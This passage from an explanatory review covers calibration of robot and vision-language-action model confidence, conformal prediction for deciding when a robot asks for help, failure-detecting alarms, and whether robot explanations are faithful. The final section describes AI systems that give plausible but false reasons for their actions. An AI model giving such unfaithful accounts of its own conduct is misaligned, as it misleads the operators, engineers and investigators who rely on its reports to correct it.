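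Zollo and Zemel found that a VLA's calibration varies between the dimensions of a robot arm's movement. A VLA may be well calibrated about opening the gripper and badly calibrated about turning the wrist, and in their tests ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. They therefore fitted a separate curve to each dimension and averaged the results. This consistently gave a lower ECE than one curve for the whole movement, by almost 20% in some cases. Separate curves can also improve discrimination, which ECE doesn't measure. They change how much each dimension counts, so they can change the order in which trials are ranked by confidence, whereas a single rising curve always keeps that order the same.

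The method works only for models such as OpenVLA and MolmoAct, whose tokens correspond to dimensions. Zollo and Zemel fitted the curves on 100 trials and tested them on the other 400 from the same ten tasks. Repeating this with 1,000 random splits shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but it doesn't show whether the curves would work on a new task.

### Asking the model how sure it is

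A robot whose planner is a general-purpose language model can state its confidence as a number. Most VLAs can't, because training them to produce movements leaves them unable to reliably answer questions about themselves. Yang and colleagues tested stated confidence in eight multimodal models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attempted the same 100 tasks in simulated homes, ranging from simple gestures to jobs such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down.

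In every round, the model received a camera image and a written list of the visible objects with their positions. It reported which requirements it had met, what its last action had changed and which requirements it would meet by the end, with a confidence for each. It then picked one of 42 ready-made actions. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator disrupted at least one step, for instance by dropping a held object or keeping a door shut. The simulator gave no error message, so the model had to detect the failure from its next observation.

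Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues think this is because progress becomes harder to judge. Early on, "nothing done yet" is usually right, but later the model must check which requirements it has met and whether they still hold. In one run, a model that was supposed to wash and then eat some bread picked up an eggplant instead, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In another, the simulator made the bread fall to the floor. The model took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was in plain view.

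Such mistakes also distorted the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the predicted share of the task completed by the end rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. A supervisor watching the forecast would have seen it rise just when the robot had wrongly reported progress.

Hindsight only partly improved the models' calibration. After each task, the models saw the final view and the full history, and judged which requirements they had met. The ECE of these judgements ranged from 9.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 35.4% for DeepSeek's model, compared with 14.4% to 55.2% for forecasts made before the task. A judgement counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right requirements. This standard was strict, but the models were supposed to state their confidence that their judgement met it.

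Yang and colleagues then fitted a curve much like the one in Platt scaling to each model's confidence, and tested it on tasks left out of the fit. This lowered ECE for judgements made after the task to between 8.6% and 13.9%. Gemini's ECE fell most, from 33.1% to 9.6%, while Haiku's hardly changed. Each model made at most 100 of these judgements, so chance could explain a good part of the remaining error. The correction keeps an operator from reading "99%" as near certainty when the model's past judgements at that confidence were right much less often, but it does not help the model notice fallen bread.

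The way a model is asked for its confidence can also affect how well calibrated its answer is. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V and two models specialised for the game Minecraft on 30 Minecraft tasks. When simply asked for its confidence, GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. When it had to devise a plan before rating its confidence, these improved to 0.15 and 0.82. The specialised models also improved but remained worse than GPT-4V, possibly because their extra training had damaged their ability to express uncertainty in words.

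The study used only five runs per task and averaged confidence over the steps of each run, which makes it harder to tell when doubt arose. Its models are also several generations old. Yang and colleagues tested much newer models at a high reasoning setting and still found overconfidence, so more reasoning before answering is at best a partial remedy.

### Learning from how runs end

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate, small network to predict success while a run is under way. The obvious way to train it is to label every moment of a failed run 0 and every moment of a successful run 1. But a run may go well for thirty steps before the bottle slips, and the labels would then mark thirty good steps as signs of failure. Temporal-difference calibration labels only the last step with the outcome. At every earlier step, the target is the network's own prediction one step later. If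 fₜ is the predicted chance of success at step t, T is the last step and y is the outcome, training minimises

Σ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps before the last. Many runs pass through similar moments, such as a gripper closing on a bottle, and some of them end well. The prediction for that moment therefore comes to reflect what usually follows, instead of the fate of one run. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where programs use it to estimate future reward. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that, when the reward is simply success or failure, the ideal estimate of future reward is also the prediction with the lowest Brier score at each step.

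The next table shows their Brier scores on tasks the predictor was not trained on. SAFE is an earlier failure detector that reads the VLA's internal activity. For comparison, a predictor that always reports 50% scores 0.25.

| Source of the confidence | Simulated arm, LIBERO-10 | Physical WidowX arm | Physical Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action probability | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.294 |
| SAFE | 0.255 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
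| SAFE with temporal-difference training | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Temporal-difference training on action probabilities alone | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.228 |

Raw action probabilities predicted success less well than a constant estimate of 50% on all three arms. A network trained on the same probabilities and the outcomes did better than 50% on all three. The probabilities therefore contain useful information about success, but they need this extra step before they can be read as chances of success. This result also helps operators whose supplier doesn't give them access to the model's internals.

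Lower Brier scores did not always bring better discrimination. On new tasks with the WidowX arm, the version of SAFE with temporal-difference training reached an AUROC of 71%, while another version reached 83%. The output of the 83% version isn't a probability, so it could rank runs by risk but not estimate how likely they were to fail.

The predictor's main weakness is that it transfers poorly to a new robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained it on the simulated arm and applied it unchanged to the WidowX, AUROC dropped to 54%, barely above chance, and the Brier score was 0.413. A developer would need to record successes and failures again for each new robot or setting, and failures on a physical robot can be expensive.

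Two newer methods also learn from outcomes. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely the VLA's internal activity resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn the score into a probability. It doesn't need action tokens, so it also suits models that output continuous movements. *CalVLA* (2026) retrains the VLA itself to give its actions higher probabilities in successful attempts than in failed ones, comparing attempts at the same task after a similar fraction of the run. It needs no extra detector, but retraining may also change how well the robot performs. Its tests measure discrimination, so they can't show that the resulting confidence is calibrated.

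### Comparing slightly different models

Many recent VLAs have no action probabilities to start from. Flow-based models begin with random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a smooth movement. At each step the network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and size of the next adjustment. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tune two copies of such a model on the same data in different orders. They give both copies the same observation and measure how far their velocities differ,

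disagreement = average of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement, so late differences count more. The idea is that training data that cover a situation well will lead both copies to the same answer. In unfamiliar situations, accidents of training have more influence and the copies drift apart.

Römer and colleagues call their score well calibrated in a different sense from the one used here. They tested whether tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates, and found rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 in three models on ten simulated tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether a given amount of disagreement means a 90% or a 40% chance of success. Converting disagreement into a probability would take a further step, such as Platt scaling on recorded outcomes,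 which they don't report.

As a warning of failure, the disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 72% averaged over simulated and physical tests, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The disagreement also helped in choosing which new demonstrations to collect. With the same number of demonstrations, a physical arm reached an average success rate of 47%, at least 8 points higher than with other ways of choosing. The method requires a second copy of a large model, and each decision took about one and a half times as long.

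Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four altered versions of a model by adding small random changes to some of its weights, which avoids training a second copy. They measure how much the planned movements vary, while the arm follows the unaltered model. In 6,000 simulated runs with displaced objects, new surroundings or altered appearances, this method detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling several movements from the unaltered model.

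The size of the random changes matters a great deal. Lee and Har chose 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a physical arm. At 0.3 on the physical arm, the AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method requires no training, but they needed 20 successful and 10 failed runs to find the right setting.

Neither method can detect a mistake that all the versions share. If the rack was on the left in every demonstration, two copies may still agree perfectly on moving left after someone has moved the rack.

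### Confidence built from separate factors

The methods so far produce one number, which doesn't tell an operator what is wrong. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a robot's self-confidence into five factors:

- how good the likely outcomes are, judged against a standard that the user sets;
- how well the planning software can solve this particular problem;
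- whether the robot's model of the world and its data are valid;
- whether its goals match what the user intended;
- how it has performed in the past.

The running example is a delivery robot that has to cross an area where an adversary is active. To assess likely outcomes, the robot simulates its plan many times in its own model of the world and checks how often, and by how much, the results beat the user's standard. The result is more useful than a percentage alone if the factors differ. For example, a robot with good expected outcomes but a weak planner for the problem might just need more computing time, whereas one with a good planner but poor expected outcomes should probably not set out.

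Israelsen and colleagues worked out calculations for only the outcome and planning factors, and demonstrated them in simulation. The three remaining factors include the validity of the world model, which may matter most for safety. If a driving program's model contains no people crossing away from crosswalks, no simulated trip will hit one, and the outcome factor will be high. The framework also assumes a planner that uses an explicit model of actions and their consequences. A VLA that turns images straight into movements usually has no such model, so calculating the outcome factor would first require a simulator or a learned model to run the plan in.

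### What physical robots add

Zollo and Zemel's trials, the household tasks and the Minecraft tests all took place in software. Zollo and Zemel note that their simulator leaves out sensor noise, delays and hardware faults, and they tested models on tasks much like the ones the models were trained on. A deployed robot would face all of these problems together with unfamiliar tasks, so its calibration could easily be worse than in the table above.

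Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used data the SAFE researchers had published from physical robots, covering 532 runs of the WidowX arm on eight tasks and 780 runs of the Franka arm on thirteen. Their tests are the most informative about calibration because they compare reported probabilities with real outcomes. Römer and colleagues tested their warning signal on another arm, which stacked bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer among unfamiliar objects. The signal reached a balanced accuracy of 73%. *VLAConf* also includes experiments on a real robot.

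Lee and Har's physical test shows the risk of judging methods by simulation alone. They trained a robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one. In 50 runs, 20 of which failed, their method had an AUROC of 0.862. A simpler detector, which only measures how unfamiliar the model's internal activity is, reached 0.948, although it had averaged 0.736 in the simulated tests. Fifty runs are too few to settle which method is better, but the simulated ranking didn't carry over to this task. One reason may be that unfamiliarity predicts failure well when the robot has only one job and little else in the scene changes.

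The Franka data contain 30 successes and 30 failures for every task, whatever the arm's normal success rate. That balance is convenient for training a predictor, but a predictor calibrated on it will estimate the chance of success at about 50% on average. If the arm succeeds 90% of the time in daily use, its estimates will be far too low until someone recalibrates it on runs with the normal mix of successes and failures.

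## Can a robot guarantee that it will stop or ask for help when it should?

A robot can guarantee this only in a limited sense. It can keep its average rate of some kinds of error below a chosen limit, as long as it works in conditions like those where its developer collected data. The main method is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to determine how many possible answers the robot must keep open. If only one answer remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person. The method doesn't need calibrated confidence, which helps because most robot models' raw confidence is poorly calibrated.

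### How past errors set a threshold

Suppose somebody tells the bottle robot to put a bottle away. The robot's planner, a language model, proposes several actions, such as putting the bottle on the rack or in the fridge, and gives each a confidence. The developer wants the right action to be among those the robot keeps open in at least 90% of cases, which leaves an error budget of 10%. Split conformal prediction, a version that roboticists use widely, takes four steps:

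1. The developer collects a calibration set, say 99 cases that played no part in training the planner, and labels the right action in each.
2. Each case gets an error score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the planner gave to the right action. If the planner gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold, q.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q. These actions form the prediction set.

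With N calibration cases and an error budget of ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the robot keeps every action with at least 15% confidence. When the planner gives 62% to the rack and 21% to the fridge, both stay in the set and the robot asks. When it gives 88% to the rack and 7% to the fridge, only the rack remains and the robot goes ahead. The coverage guarantee is

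P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof works by ranking the new case's error score, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 known ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it can't be larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set includes the right action.

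Cases are "of the same kind" here if they are exchangeable, which *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) defines as equally likely to appear in any order. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, but it fails if the calibration cases all involved plastic bottles and the new ones involve glass.

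The argument does not depend on how good the planner is. A poor planner often gives the right action low confidence, which raises q, enlarges the prediction sets and makes the robot ask more often. Accurate confidences still help, because the sets are as small as possible on average if the planner's confidences are the true probabilities.

The number of calibration cases matters in two ways. First, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 cases, the true rate is typically within about 3 points of 90%. Second, a smaller error budget needs a larger calibration set. A budget of 10% needs at least 9 cases, and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, k is larger than N, so no score can serve as the threshold and the robot has to keep every action open.

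### Asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In the paper's main example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for an option not listed. The model then answers its own multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives to each letter is the confidence in that step. Comparing the probabilities of letters rather than whole sentences avoids a bias caused by differences in sentence length. If the prediction set holds one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right step or, if it isn't there, halts the robot.

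Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with bowls and blocks, using instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. They ran 200 trials for each kind of vagueness with a target of 85%, and KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives. One alternative, Simple Set, treats the model's confidences as accurate and adds steps in order until their confidences total the target. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set on the most ambiguous instructions.

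They then used two physical robots, an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences and a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted Simple Set's target until it chose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
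| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help often. The toy-food arm asked at 58% of its steps and completed only 8% of its runs without help. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model, Google's PaLM 2, with the weaker GPT-3.5, the right-plan rate stayed at 87% but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, and the larger prediction sets compensated for this bias. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often a robot asks, so a robot that asked every time would satisfy it. Developers can reduce the number of questions by improving the planner. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language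 model to account for the later conformal step, which produced smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so it excludes cases where the robot picks the right bowl but drops it. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. If the text describes a metal bowl as plastic, the planner may be highly confident in the wrong plan, and calibration on correctly described scenes will not detect the error.

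Third, Ren and colleagues assume that the person who answers always picks the right step if it is in the set, and they ran their experiments on that basis. If the kitchen robot asks in 67 of 100 runs and the person answers wrongly one time in ten, up to 7 more runs fail. An operator who answers dozens of questions a day could well be wrong more often.

### Guarantees for a whole task

A 90% guarantee for each step gives little assurance over a long task, because every step adds another chance of a miss. The ranking argument also fails within a task. Where the robot puts the first object changes what it sees when it reaches for the second, so the steps aren't exchangeable.

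Ren and colleagues avoid both problems by treating a whole task as a single case. The task's error score is 1 minus the lowest confidence given to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step task received 80%, 30% and 60%, the score is 0.70. The developer finds the threshold q from these task scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the lowest confidence is at least 1 − q, all the others are too, so with a 10% budget, the right action stays in the set at every step in at least 90% of tasks. Longer tasks have more steps where the right action could receive low confidence, which tends to raise the threshold and make the robot ask for help more often, even at easy steps.

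Two systems from 2026 use this kind of calibration but differ in what the robot does when it is unsure. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with a robot that understands its instruction but can't carry it out. The robot samples several movements from its control model. A second network predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes the predicted result in words, such as the block going into the back right hole. The vision-language model then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above".

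If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks the person which result they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and uses the correction to train an addition to its control model. The error score uses the lowest confidence given to any acceptable movement, so that the set is likely to contain all of them. The robot should therefore ask instead of guessing when an instruction fits two holes equally well.

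Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over choosing movements without calibration. Their approach addresses the gap between correct plans and completed tasks in the kitchen test, because the options now describe what the robot's own movements would achieve. But the guarantee now covers choosing the right response, which includes handing the job to a person if the robot can't do it, so a factory robot could meet a 90% guarantee while seldom finishing a job by itself.

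A robot exploring an empty flat may have nobody to ask. In *CPNAV*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) send a robot to find an object, such as a bed, in a home it has never seen. A vision-language model scores the possible directions, and the robot discards those that score below a conformal threshold. If none are left, it returns to an earlier junction with an untried direction. The calibration set consists of 500 simulated searches, each scored by the weakest step on the best route found.

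The robot found its target in 86% of 200 searches in one set of simulated homes, compared with 81% when it simply followed the highest score. In two real flats, it succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 of 24. These are useful gains, though the four-trial difference in the flats is weak evidence.

The guarantee adds little here. Chen and colleagues allowed an error rate of 30% in simulation and 45% in the flats, so they guaranteed success rates of only 70% and 55%, and the uncalibrated robot exceeded both. The improvement came from wasting fewer steps on poor directions, which is valuable but doesn't require a guarantee. The proof assumes that a route exists, that the robot moves reliably and that it has enough steps to try every direction it has kept. For the real flats, it also assumes that simulated searches are exchangeable with real ones.

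### How often is the robot wrong when it acts alone?

A guarantee that holds on average can still allow a high error rate in the cases that matter most, those where the robot acts alone. Suppose a robot with a 90% guarantee handles 100 cases, and the right action is missing from the set in 10 of them. It acts alone in 50 cases and asks for help in the other 50. If all 10 misses are among the 50 where it acts alone, it is wrong in 20% of its own actions, even though the guarantee holds. If it had acted alone in only 20 cases and all 10 misses were among them, it would be wrong in half.

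Misses also do more harm when the robot acts without asking. If it shows a person three actions and none is right, the person can halt it, but if the set contains a single wrong action, the robot carries it out. An overconfident planner produces this kind of miss, for example by giving 95% to the metal bowl. KnowNo's kitchen robot acted alone in 33 of every 100 runs and had the wrong plan in 13 of every 100. In the worst case, all the wrong plans were in runs where it acted alone, and it was wrong in 39% of those runs. A developer who cares about unsupervised mistakes should count them separately, which requires a larger calibration set because the robot acts alone in only some of the cases.

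Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each case, so that a robot facing a particular bottle on a particular rack would have a 90% chance of keeping the right action among its options. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can provide this from a finite calibration set, unless its prediction sets include everything. The ranking argument doesn't extend to individual cases because an exact scene usually occurs only once, so there are no earlier errors from that scene to rank a new error against.

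A workable compromise is to divide the cases into groups and find a threshold for each. Marques and Berenson do this for a simulated robot that moves over normal and slippery ground. Here the prediction set is a region of space that should contain the robot's next position 90% of the time, and the error score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Their system, OCULAR, compresses the camera's view of the ground ahead into six numbers. A decision tree then groups situations by these numbers, the speed and the command, so that errors within each group are similar in size. The developer calibrates the threshold for each group on data that wasn't used to build the tree.

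| Calibration | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% |
| One threshold for all cases | 100% | 62–72% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover four maps. The average for the single threshold is misleading, because 100% on two-thirds of the cases and 70% on the rest still comes to 90%. Its regions were also 40 to 53 times larger than necessary on normal ground, so a planner would have steered the robot around a lot of empty floor.

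OCULAR achieved its figures without any data from the map being tested, because icy ground looks much the same everywhere. It did need 176,000 to 242,000 recorded movements per test from other slippery ground. Its guarantee holds for one movement at a time, and Marques and Berenson do not claim that a plan of several movements is safe. Within a group, the guarantee is again only an average. If some of the ice is wet but looks the same to the camera as the rest, the robot may still slide out of its predicted region far too often on the wet ice.

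### Alarms from inside the model

The systems above narrow down a short list of options, but a VLA produces a continuous stream of movements, so researchers instead calibrate an alarm that can interrupt a run. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the VLA's internal activity just before the model turns it into a movement. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs from several tasks, converts this activity into a failure score at every step. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

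The threshold changes over the run because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be alarming during a simple carry. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin set by conformal prediction. With an error budget of 10%, a new successful run has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold throughout.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the developer calibrates the threshold only on successful runs. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Calibrating on failed runs would limit missed failures by the same ranking argument, but only if those runs were exchangeable with future failures, and robots keep failing in new ways.

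Experiments are therefore needed to find out how many failures the detector catches. In simulated tests with three VLAs, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative and 0.55 for the average action probability. On a physical Franka arm, no detector exceeded 0.64 on new tasks. The paper suggests that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

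An alarm also has to come in time. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when each one started to go wrong. In their two example runs, SAFE raised the alarm too early in one and too late in the other. They blame its training labels, which count even the part of a failed run before anything went wrong as failure. Across three VLAs, SAFE's AUROC for whole runs on new tasks was between 0.55 and 0.73. This is lower than the original results, perhaps partly because the detector was trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones, roughly the reverse of the original split.

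Ma and colleagues then trained a detector with the exact moment of failure marked in 15% of the runs from the training tasks. For π0, a widely used flow-based VLA, the detector's AUROC on new tasks rose from 0.68 to 0.82. For OpenVLA, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Better labels evidently help only if the model's internal activity shows some sign of the coming failure.

### When conditions change

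Every guarantee so far depends on exchangeability, which distribution shift breaks. Suppose the bottle robot's owner replaces the plastic bottles with glass ones, and the planner assigns lower confidence to the right action. If 30% of the new error scores are above the old threshold, coverage falls from 90% to 70%. The robot would give no sign of the drop, because it can't compute an error score until somebody tells it the right answer.

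*SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and then tested them on new ones. In two of five sets of tests, successful runs stayed below the threshold about as often as intended. In the other three, successful runs crossed it more often than the error limit allowed, so the robot would have stopped too many of them. None of the competing detectors stayed within the limit in all five sets either.

One response is to calibrate on the changes the developer expects. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) make small changes to familiar tasks, such as adding a distracting object or rewording the instruction, and run the VLA again. They use these runs, called contrast sets, to train SAFE's detector and to set its threshold. They then test the detector under larger changes, which on the physical robot included clutter, different lighting and new objects.

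They report F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The table shows the average F1 over nine error budgets from 10% to 90%.

| Detector | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Physical π0 | Physical π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

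SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. The last row shows the score of an alarm that always sounds. This is a useful check because F1 does not count good runs in which the alarm correctly stays silent, so an alarm that always sounds scores high when most runs fail, as they did here on the physical robot. Such an alarm is useless in practice, but it scored well above SAFECAST with the physical π0.

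The results look worse at the settings an operator would probably choose. With a 10% error budget for false alarms, F1 for the physical π0 was 0.17 with SAFE and 0.30 with SAFECAST, so both detectors must have missed more than half of the failures. The alarm threshold could only be set roughly, because Rajaprakash and colleagues had at most 23 successful runs to set it with, 14 of them under the original conditions.

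In simulation, contrast sets that pooled every kind of alteration tried, including lighting and table textures, generally worked less well than sets with only distracting objects and rewordings. The researchers also acknowledge that contrast sets don't restore exchangeability, so although the threshold suits the new conditions better, the false-alarm limit is no longer guaranteed.

Local calibration, as in OCULAR, handles a different kind of change. If a larger share of the floor is slippery in the new building than in the old ones, a separate threshold for slippery ground still holds, because only the mix of surfaces has changed. Local calibration doesn't protect the robot on a surface that was absent from the calibration data.

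Alternatively, the robot can keep adjusting the threshold during use. In a simple version, it raises q by 0.09 whenever the right action was missing from its set and lowers it by 0.01 whenever it was there. These adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% even if conditions change. Marques and Berenson note that such online methods need no calibration set, but that their guarantees hold only in the long run and don't distinguish between inputs. The robot also has to find out the right answer after every case, even when it didn't ask. After a sudden change, it may miss several times in a row before the threshold has adjusted enough, and if it is handling glass bottles, each miss could break one.

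## Why is it not enough for a robot's explanation to be plausible?

People use a robot's explanation to decide what to do next, and a plausible explanation that gives a false reason can lead them to do the wrong thing. To support a sound decision, an explanation usually has to be both plausible and faithful to what produced the robot's action. The damage from a false reason depends on who is listening and what they have to decide.

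### What listeners do with a reason

An operator may rely on a robot's explanation when deciding whether to take over, and a plausible but wrong explanation can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a self-driving car slows down and its screen shows "slowing for the cyclist ahead". The safety driver sees a cyclist and leaves the car in control. But the car slowed because low sun had dazzled its front camera, and the software reduces speed whenever the image is poor. If the screen had shown that, the driver would have taken the wheel. Checking the explanation didn't reveal the error, because there was a cyclist and the car did slow down.

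A plausible explanation can be false, and an engineer who believes it may repair the wrong thing. Sakai and Nagai imagine a household robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that it bought the replacement "because the old cup was dirty". An engineer who believes this has no reason to inspect the gripper. If the owner complains about the expense, the engineer may change how the robot judges dirt, which won't stop it from breaking cups.

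A plausible but false explanation can mislead an investigator who has to work out who or what was at fault. The Cruise taxi finally stopped because of an odd wheel reading. Suppose it had logged "stopping because there is a person under the car". An investigator would probably have believed this, concluded that the car could detect a person underneath it, and recommended faster detection. But the car might not have stopped when it did if all four wheels had kept turning evenly, even with a person underneath.

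*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (discussed below), lists five ways people use explanations: to learn something, to check that the explainer has understood, to correct the explainer, to assign blame and to persuade. Only persuasion works as well with a false reason as with a true one. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

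### Why satisfied listeners prove little

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness and should test them separately. They write about language-processing software, but the argument applies equally to robots. In one of their examples, one component of a program makes decisions and a second writes explanations for them. Developers train the second component on explanations written by people, so it learns to write what a person would find natural, whether or not that matches how the first component reached its decision.

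They also describe a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

People can't test whether an explanation is faithful to a program's reasoning by rating it, because anyone who could tell would already understand the program and wouldn't need the explanation. Raters can only judge whether the explanation is plausible, meaning that its reasons make sense to them. Comparing it with an explanation written by a person has the same flaw. If a program reaches a wrong decision for an odd reason, a faithful explanation should give that odd reason, but it would score poorly because it differs from the person's explanation.

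In Sakai and Nagai's example, people accept joint pain as a reason for diagnosing influenza, but nobody would accept a scraped knee, even if it was an important basis for the program's diagnosis. The scraped knee would be the more useful explanation for an engineer, because it would show that the program had learned something absurd.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a recent example of what questionnaires can measure. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In an online survey, people read about six situations involving a pancake-making robot or a search-and-rescue drone. One group received a full explanation of each action, with all the goals, beliefs and preferences behind it. Another received a shorter, contrastive explanation of why the machine did one thing instead of another, and a third received no explanation.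 Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing careless and inconsistent ones.

Survey participants reported how much they trusted the machine and whether they thought it had acted correctly. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality and how well they felt they understood the machine. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot, although people didn't rate the contrastive explanations higher in quality. Neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were less convinced that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation.

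Winikoff's software derives its explanations from a model of the agent's goals and plans, which is a good reason to think they are faithful, but the participants had no way to check whether they were. If the software had invented reasons that fitted the situations equally well, the ratings could have been the same. The study set out to measure preference, trust and perceived understanding, so a developer couldn't cite such ratings as evidence that a robot's explanations are true.

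Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measuring whether an explanation improves people's decisions doesn't test whether it is faithful, though it is a more demanding test than asking whether people like it. They imagine a program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the program relied on. A robot's explanations could help an operator in the same way, by sounding sensible before successes and odd before failures, but they wouldn't help an engineer find the fault.

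Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the assumption that a model's explanations are faithful because its developers designed it to be understandable. In their view, this claim needs testing like any other. The same caution applies to a driving model that writes its reasons before it moves.

### What explanations do to trust

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested how a robot's explanations affect trust and decisions in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). They analyzed data from 140 people, who each worked with one of six versions of a simulated scout robot. In each of three missions, the person had to search eight buildings. The robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. Entering a dangerous building without protective gear was fatal and forced the team to start again, but putting the gear on or taking it off took time, for example 30 seconds.

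Half of the versions were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about 17% of their recommendations were wrong. The robot gave its recommendation alone, with its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The table shows the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

| What the faulty robot added | Trust (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
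|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 | 3.7 | 72% | 52% |
| Its confidence | 6.2 | 5.5 | 92% | 97% |
| Its sensor readings | 6.1 | 5.7 | 87% | 94% |

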